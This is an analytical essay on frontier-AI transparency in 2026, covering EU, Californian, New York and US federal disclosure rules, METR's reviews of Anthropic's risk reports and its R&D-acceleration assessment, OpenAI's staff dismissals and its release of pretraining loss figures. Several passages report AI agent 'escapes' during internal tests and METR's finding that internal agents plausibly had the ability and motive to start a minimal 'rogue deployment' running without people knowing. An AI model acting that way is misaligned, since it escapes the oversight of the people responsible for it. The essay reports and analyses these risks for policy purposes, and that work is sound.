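The AI Office had just sent Anthropic and OpenAI more questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the questions covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. The Act's exemption for some research activities is a difficulty because these incidents happened during internal tests.

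Enforcement has therefore given European officials more information than they had a year earlier. The public mostly knows which subjects the questions covered, and knows much less about the answers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies much more on publication. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

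Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers of a voluntary system card often cannot tell whether anything is missing.

Some information goes only to the state. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office also receives large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These filings are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised incident summaries each year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

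SB 53 does not require developers to disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training compute. It also does not require them to notify the state when a model crosses 10²⁶ operations, whereas the EU requires them to notify the Commission when a model crosses its own threshold. Few people would doubt that the leading models from OpenAI or Google qualify under SB 53, but officials might have to ask a smaller developer close to 10²⁶ before they knew whether the law applied.

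Public frameworks let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and the disagreement was about how to read the framework's wording. The group could make the accusation, and OpenAI had to answer it, because the framework was public. If OpenAI had filed it confidentially, only the state could have raised the question.

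New York's RAISE Act now resembles SB 53. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the legislature's text with wording taken directly from the California law, as Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported. She signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and AI Law Wiki's *News April 2026* (2026) records that the amendments have since become law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers, but no company has yet had to comply with the act.

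California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers training data and has no compute threshold. It applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians since 2022. Developers must publish a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, a rough number of data points, when they collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing. The summary might name a dataset worth checking, but the law does not require a searchable list of works.

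xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and to speak against their will. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision, and the court had not ruled ten days later. If xAI wins, other companies are likely to use the same argument against other compulsory disclosures.

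Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the Californian and European summaries describe what is in a dataset but not the practices, standards and reasons behind it. This is a serious gap for judging risk, because a list of sources does not show which documents a lab filtered out, how often it repeated the rest, or why.

The table compares the main regimes.

| Regime | What officials receive | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
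|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023 | Training plans, security and test results above 10²⁶ operations | Nothing required | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, technical documentation, risk reports, serious incidents | Training-data summary, list of systemic-risk models, some safety summaries | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, report with each new frontier model | In force |
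| California AB 2013 | Nothing separate | Training-data summary | In force, xAI's appeal pending |
| New York RAISE Act | Incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as SB 53 | Begins January 2027 |

None of these regimes requires a lab to publish its training compute, parameter count or loss.

### Public or confidential disclosure

A company can tell a regulator things that it could not safely publish. Google's argument that a FLOP figure could help competitors and attackers is a poor reason to withhold the figure from an official legally bound to keep it secret. The same is true of details of biological weapons tests. Confidential filings may therefore reveal much more than publications do, and the EU's technical documentation is far more detailed than its public summaries. Government files can still leak, though, and a collection of every lab's methods would attract spies.

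Academics and forecasters cannot see what labs file confidentially with regulators. The European Commission may know the training compute of a leading closed model to two significant figures while Epoch AI still has to estimate it. The team that found the error in the Chinchilla formula did not work for a regulator, so it could not have found the error if the formula had appeared only in a confidential filing.

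The AI Office also needs the skill to notice when a compute figure looks wrong or when a company has tested its model too gently. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several research groups, two members of the European Parliament and scientists including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims such as reported compute use and test results.

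Regulators compete with the labs for people who could assess what the labs disclose. In June 2026, Celia Ford wrote in Transformer that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times the median salary of an American professor of economics or philosophy. Public agencies would struggle to match that. Ford also worried that experts who hope to join a lab may become less willing to criticise it.

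Governments could combine confidential reporting with public disclosure. A company would file exact figures with the regulator, which would publish each model's total compute a year later, rounded to one significant figure. Competitors would learn little that was still useful, and forecasters would regain the compute series they lost after GPT-4.

Dean Ball, then a policy researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, argued in Time in October 2024 that public transparency has to come before substantive rules. They disagreed about how much regulation AI needs, but agreed that the public and lawmakers knew too little about what was happening in the labs to settle the question, and that rules written in ignorance could easily be wrong. Their article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, proposed that labs tell the public when a model in development reaches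 a major new capability, publish how they intend their models to behave and why they consider them safe, and protect employees who report dangers.

This is a good argument against relying on confidential filing alone, because voters and most legislators cannot judge a rule from evidence that only the regulator has seen. It is a weaker argument for delaying regulation. If a model is already dangerous, waiting for a public debate also carries risk, and a regulator can learn from enforcing a modest rule. The proposals focus on safety disclosure and leave out parameters and training compute, so they would help forecasters less than legislators. Ball later advised the White House on AI, and in June 2026 announced a move to OpenAI.

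### What officials in Washington would learn

In 2026 the American government began to control releases before Congress had passed any general disclosure law, the reverse of what Ball and Kokotajlo had recommended. On 2 June, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary vetting of advanced models. Later that month, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, citing the same hacking concerns that had blocked Anthropic's Fable model.

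In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. The delay was reportedly meant in part to give officials time to finish building their own tests. Hashim was glad the government was acting at all but noted that it had no defined standards for what made a model safe to release. The arrangement could give officials early access to a model, but outsiders learned of it from leaks and had no published criteria or results for judging the decision.

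Congress has since considered more formal arrangements. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models, but each would give officials different kinds of information.

The FRONTIER Act relies most on disclosure. The version introduced in July would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce could license those organisations (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Officials would then rely partly on reviewers who had looked inside the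 company. A revised version from Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding federal safety standards, so its value would depend heavily on the quality of what companies and reviewers reported.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put the burden of producing evidence on them. An official who found the evidence too thin could withhold approval until the company supplied more. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company can release a model with a thin report and wait to see whether the state objects.

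The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see problems that a company had missed or left out of its reports, an ability Virkkunen said the Commission lacked. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

The draft package from which the FRONTIER Act came would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Trahan's office said these included AB 2013, the California law that requires public summaries of training data. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so Californians would keep those summaries whichever of them passed.

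## Unreleased models and the outsiders allowed to examine them

An internal model is one that a developer has trained and may be using but has not released. Companies usually publish safety documents when they release a model, so their staff can use an internal one for months before the public learns that it exists. Outsiders can test it only if the company invites them.

Anthropic had at least three unreleased models in early November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measure, called them Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. The public knew about Model 2 because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered it in August. Anthropic considered the model slightly more capable overall than Mythos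 5, though weaker in some areas.

Forecasters' indexes usually leave out internal models, so they show the frontier as it was some months earlier. This delay matters more because labs use those models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of what outsiders can test. If internal models double its rate of progress, outsiders miss as much improvement in those four months as they would previously have missed in eight.

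Unreleased models can also be dangerous, because an AI agent working inside a lab may have access to the lab's code and computers. In January 2025, METR argued on these grounds that testing a model just before release did not adequately manage its risks. Most safety documents are still tied to releases. California receives summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use, but keeps them confidential. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic. One is that the company wrote a second, weaker safety framework with no binding provisions on internal deployments.

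The public therefore depends on the labs themselves, and on the few outsiders they invite in, for most evidence about internal models.

### METR's first reviews

A risk report is a developer's argument about how much danger its models pose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, considered whether the company's models might act on their own, against Anthropic's intentions, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not fully negligible.

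For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its draft report both with and without the passages it planned to redact before publication, so METR could see exactly what other readers would miss. METR also asked follow-up questions and received more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. According to METR (2025), both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR could publicly describe the evidence and the redactions, but could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of questions.

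METR thought the exercise came much closer than earlier ones to the outside scrutiny it wanted. But it warned that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's sabotage reports, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR a draft of its own internal review and five passages it had removed from the public version of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also had results from its own tests of the model. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, with some exceptions.

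In both cases Anthropic made the argument and METR checked it. Such a reviewer can find weak steps and missing evidence, but may not notice a danger the developer never mentioned.

Redactions do not always weaken a review. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR redacted longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some details of a checklist, and background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. Lucas Sato listed these redactions in an online comment and wrote that none had affected METR's conclusions. Readers could still follow how METR had reached those conclusions.

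### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, presents METR's own risk assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw reasoning, which customers of most closed models no longer see. The companies also provided unpublished information, such as how their staff used the models.

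METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running on their own without people knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that the finding applied to all four companies. But the models were still too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage.

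Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion by testing released models, because it depended on what unreleased models could do and how the companies used them. It is also more specific than anything in the published system cards about how dangerous a company's internal use of AI might be.

METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could then approve which of its unpublished evidence METR made public. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could not verify this, but they at least knew that METR did not think the public version was misleading.

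The report was about two months out of date when it appeared. METR had called the exercise a pilot and planned to start another round within months because the models were improving so fast.

### Checking Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

Also in May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported it.

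Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) considered the results weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

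METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job by itself. Six months later, METR concluded that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's research in this way.

METR had no specific redactions to comment on in this case. But its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's argument depended heavily on evidence the company had summarised or left out, including its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. The number of redactions is a poor measure of secrecy because a company does not need to redact evidence it never included.

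Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered its models as of 15 July. METR reviewed two parts of it separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

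The outside reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and on its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

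This is more worrying than Anthropic's overall verdict of low risk suggests. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, it will probably rise with the next generation, whereas risk kept down by safeguards may stay low as models improve.

METR's review of the other part, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

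*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than saying the figure was less than two.

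The public statement fit Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have fit a figure of 1.3 equally well. A forecaster could not have known which figure was closer, and only a reviewer with the private version could show that the wording was misleading.

METR published this conclusion 113 days after the date the risk report covered. By then, Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. Even a review based on privileged access may therefore describe models that the company has already surpassed.

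### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of that was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. If AI systems substantially accelerate the development of their successors, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly.

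Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the project and carried out around fifteen interviews. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and records of how much its employees used AI. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

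The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader work where success is harder to define.

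METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain and that other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If AI was responsible for 80% of the extra speed, without it Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

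The 80% estimate is much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend. METR could calculate the trend from test scores, but nobody could observe how quickly Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

Staff gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what employees had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff had answered with little effort, and an individual's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

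Even if every answer were accurate, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time goes into work that AI speeds up twelvefold and half into waiting for training runs. The project then takes 54% as long as before, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. This example is not METR's, but it shows how very high personal estimates could be compatible with a doubling overall.

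Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting human researchers and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet driving progress, although there were signs that they soon would matter more. METR saw no evidence that shortages of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of these obstacles had changed several times as it received more information.

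METR said it might have underestimated the acceleration if growth was still speeding up or if Anthropic automated more of its research. It might have overestimated the acceleration because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Team members disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

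The result was higher than at least some observers had expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Many people at METR had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, but he was surprised that METR was.

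### How internal models change the trend

Anthropic's progress looks quite different if only its released models are counted. Mowshowitz writes that one could then argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, a class of models Anthropic introduced in 2026, and that the rate of progress did not otherwise change. Internal models score too high for that explanation to work.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models. The table also shows how the result changes with other choices.

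| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with newer internal models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. The internal models matter more because they help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress.

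Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year, then made 1.9 units in the year to October 2026. If the extra 0.9 came from a single jump, the company would return to its earlier rate and reach a total of 2.9 units after another year. If the new rate continued, it would reach 3.8. Both explanations fit the October 2026 total, but a year later they differ by almost a year of progress at the old rate.

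The figure for all developers is lower, even though their models are also part of the frontier. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Alternatively, Anthropic might have tuned its models less to benchmarks than other developers did. METR did not settle the question, so the 1.9 figure should not be applied to the whole industry.

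METR also had far fewer internal results from other companies. An outside forecaster would need the same kind of access to OpenAI and Google to tell whether either is accelerating as much as Anthropic.

Based on the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

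### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

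The next table compares what METR studied with the main thing readers could learn about it.

| What METR studied | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| Test scores, including those of unreleased models | The benchmark trend, with a confidence interval |
| Growth in training compute | That it did not cause the acceleration |
| Causes of the acceleration | That AI probably accounted for most of it, but not exactly how |
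| Possible obstacles to further progress | That METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months |
| The data Anthropic supplied | A summary in place of the detailed description |

Readers can therefore examine the benchmark result much more easily than the rest. They know roughly what index METR used and how much its answer varied with the method, but they have little way to check whether METR was right about obstacles to the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted that analysis. The gap is important because, if nothing stops the acceleration, progress could be much faster over the next year than over the last one.

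METR acknowledged that it had not achieved transparency about the evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Because the public could not weigh the evidence or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, it had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considered ideal. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

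Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was concerned about.

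McCandlish thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the advantages and disadvantages. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The roadmap argument is strong for specific methods. A rival that learned exactly which research tasks to hand over to AI, and how, could save months of trial and error. OpenAI had a weaker reason to withhold GPT-4's total training compute, since competitors would have learned much less from it about what to do. The roadmap argument also fits Bostrom's warning that sharing capability research could make a race tighter.

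The risk of helping competitors does not justify every redaction equally. Competitors had already learned from the published report that AI assistance was probably doubling the pace at Anthropic, which gives them a reason to invest in it. A rounded figure for past algorithmic progress, or a general account of why METR doubted that data would run short, might not help them much more. Only someone who has read both versions can say how much of the missing material would have shown competitors how to proceed.

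Commercial and safety reasons point in the same direction here, as they did with GPT-4. Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing in November that could have been the largest ever. A finding that its models were improving twice as fast might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to tell whether a more dramatic report or a milder one would have served the company better. McCandlish said that Anthropic and METR had started the process earlier in the year because they expected progress to keep accelerating.

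Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the existing ones were worth accepting if METR could not have published the report without them. He also suggested that Congress should demand the full version from Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. Giving it to Congress would address the roadmap argument better than publishing it would, but academics and forecasters would still not see the evidence.

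### Who chooses the evaluator and who approves the text

Anthropic invited METR, decided what data to give it and could remove information from its report. Each of these gave Anthropic some influence over what the public learned, though none of them shows that METR's conclusions were wrong. The terms have varied between projects.

| METR's work in 2026 | The company's power over the text | How the company used it |
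|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Each company approved the use of its unpublished evidence | METR noted any redactions that were important to its conclusions |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Review of the automated R&D section, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
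| Acceleration assessment, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The right to veto is more troubling than the right to redact, even though Anthropic did not use it. If a company blocks a review, the public may never learn that it was written. Published reviews would then be more favourable on average than all the reviews the evaluator wrote. With redactions, readers at least know that something is missing, provided the evaluator can tell them.

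Evaluators may also soften their criticism in advance. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from Anthropic, and said that none of their conclusions changed. Their published verdict was severe, which is some evidence that the veto did not intimidate them. METR was also willing to say that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It depends on donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. The companies do give METR access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In the acceleration assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data.

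Access may matter more than money, because METR cannot study a developer's internal models if the developer stops inviting it, and no public authority can order the company to let METR back in. No neutral board of the kind researchers proposed in 2021 chose METR for any of these projects.

The public also depends heavily on one organisation, METR, which carried out all the reviews described here. If METR has a blind spot, other evaluators may not be able to notice it. Giving several groups the same evidence would make any agreement between them more convincing and show where they disagree.

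Companies take a risk when they let outsiders see more. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its August update. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had not obtained any sensitive information. But a group that holds unpublished evidence from several frontier labs is an attractive target, so the labs have a legitimate reason to limit what it can take away.

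Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company as part of its commitment to slow the development of frontier AI. McCandlish described these embedded evaluators as separate from METR's acceleration project, which had begun well before. Jurkovic and colleagues had also agreed to their review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators. They noted that they had less access than Anthropic announced and expected different terms in future.

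Embedded evaluators could examine a new model soon after training, which would shorten the months-long wait for an outside assessment. They could also notice things that nobody had thought to put in a risk report. But working inside the company does not by itself give them the right to publish what they find. If they need the company's permission, the public may learn less from them than from evaluators who have less access but control the final text of their reports.

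### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

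The three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and argued that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share information for good safety reasons and still break a reasonable confidentiality rule. Companies need such rules to let outsiders see unpublished work. But if the rules are vague, or if managers apply them more strictly to unwelcome disclosures, staff will avoid contact that the company officially permits. Outsiders cannot judge which happened at OpenAI without seeing the relevant policies and messages.

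The dismissals may have the same effect on other employees regardless of who was right. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. METR relied on about fifteen staff interviews for its work at Anthropic, and an evaluator would learn much less from interviews if employees thought a frank answer could get them fired.

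David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned in the same week as the dismissals, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi). He complained that the companies building AI were not being nearly careful enough, and that new rules would achieve little unless their culture changed too.

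## OpenAI's release of its pretraining record and what it says about earlier guesses

On 22 November 2026, six weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted a graph of the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining but has had no post-training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that labs usually treat such data as closely guarded trade secrets.

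OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. For more than a year it had tested its models on open mathematics problems, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expected further major new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not know what they would be.

He acknowledged that the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. He published them anyway because he wanted labs to agree on shared safety measures, and thought this was urgent enough to outweigh that disadvantage. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had given safety as a reason to withhold technical details. Under his proposal, labs would set common limits based partly on log-perplexity, and would not train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches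 Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit or date.

### Converting the numbers

Log-perplexity (L) is an average of negative logarithms, so anyone can turn it back into a probability:

p = e^(−L)

Here p is the typical probability the model gave to the actual next token, calculated as a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average.

The formula assumes natural logarithms. Pachocki called the measure equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which researchers normally calculate that way, but he did not state the base. The GPT-4 report's loss graph used bits, which are base 2, so the table gives both versions.

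| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability, natural logarithm | Probability, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 54% |
| Model that began solving open problems | 0.76 | 47% | 59% |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | 62% |

The gain from 40% to 47% compounds with every token. The 0.76 model would assign a typical 100-token stretch of the test data about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4 would (e^15, using natural logarithms).

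The values also depend heavily on the test data. In natural logarithms, GPT-4's score corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, while GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank. Most of that gap probably arises because OpenAI measured the new figures on computer code, whose closing brackets and repeated names make it much easier to predict than English prose.

### Grading the dispute over pretraining

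In late 2024, outsiders disagreed about whether larger pretraining runs still produced much better models. They can now check some of their guesses, at least for OpenAI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had a loss of 0.902. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw little difference on the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

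| What outsiders thought | What the losses show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recent pretraining had disappointed | Loss fell by only about 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3 | Largely right |
| GPT-4.5's larger run had still improved the base model | GPT-4.5 scored 0.876, against 0.91 for GPT-4 | Right |
| GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's and worse than GPT-4.5's | Supported but not proved |
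| The pause in pretraining was temporary | Loss fell quickly in 2026 | Right |
| Larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile | Base models improved a lot in 2026, but OpenAI did not disclose their compute | Doubtful |

The journalists who reported that OpenAI was getting disappointing results were right, but their explanations may have been wrong. GPT-4.5 was by far the largest OpenAI model of the period and had a clearly lower loss, so scaling up still had some effect.

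Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 also looks accurate. OpenAI's methods presumably did not get worse during 2025, so if it had pretrained GPT-5.2 with as much compute as GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 should have reached a loss at least as low. The comparison is indirect because it uses GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, and because Epoch AI was estimating total training compute, which includes post-training.

Outsiders could test only the finished model, so they could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception fitted two explanations equally well. Either the large pretraining run had failed, or it had succeeded and users were comparing the result with smaller models that had reasoning training. Forecasters tried to choose between these explanations using prices, a remark about clusters of chips and a comparison with Llama. A single loss figure, which OpenAI had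 at the time, would have been more informative than all three. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team insisted on using loss and perplexity as its core measures rather than task benchmarks, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

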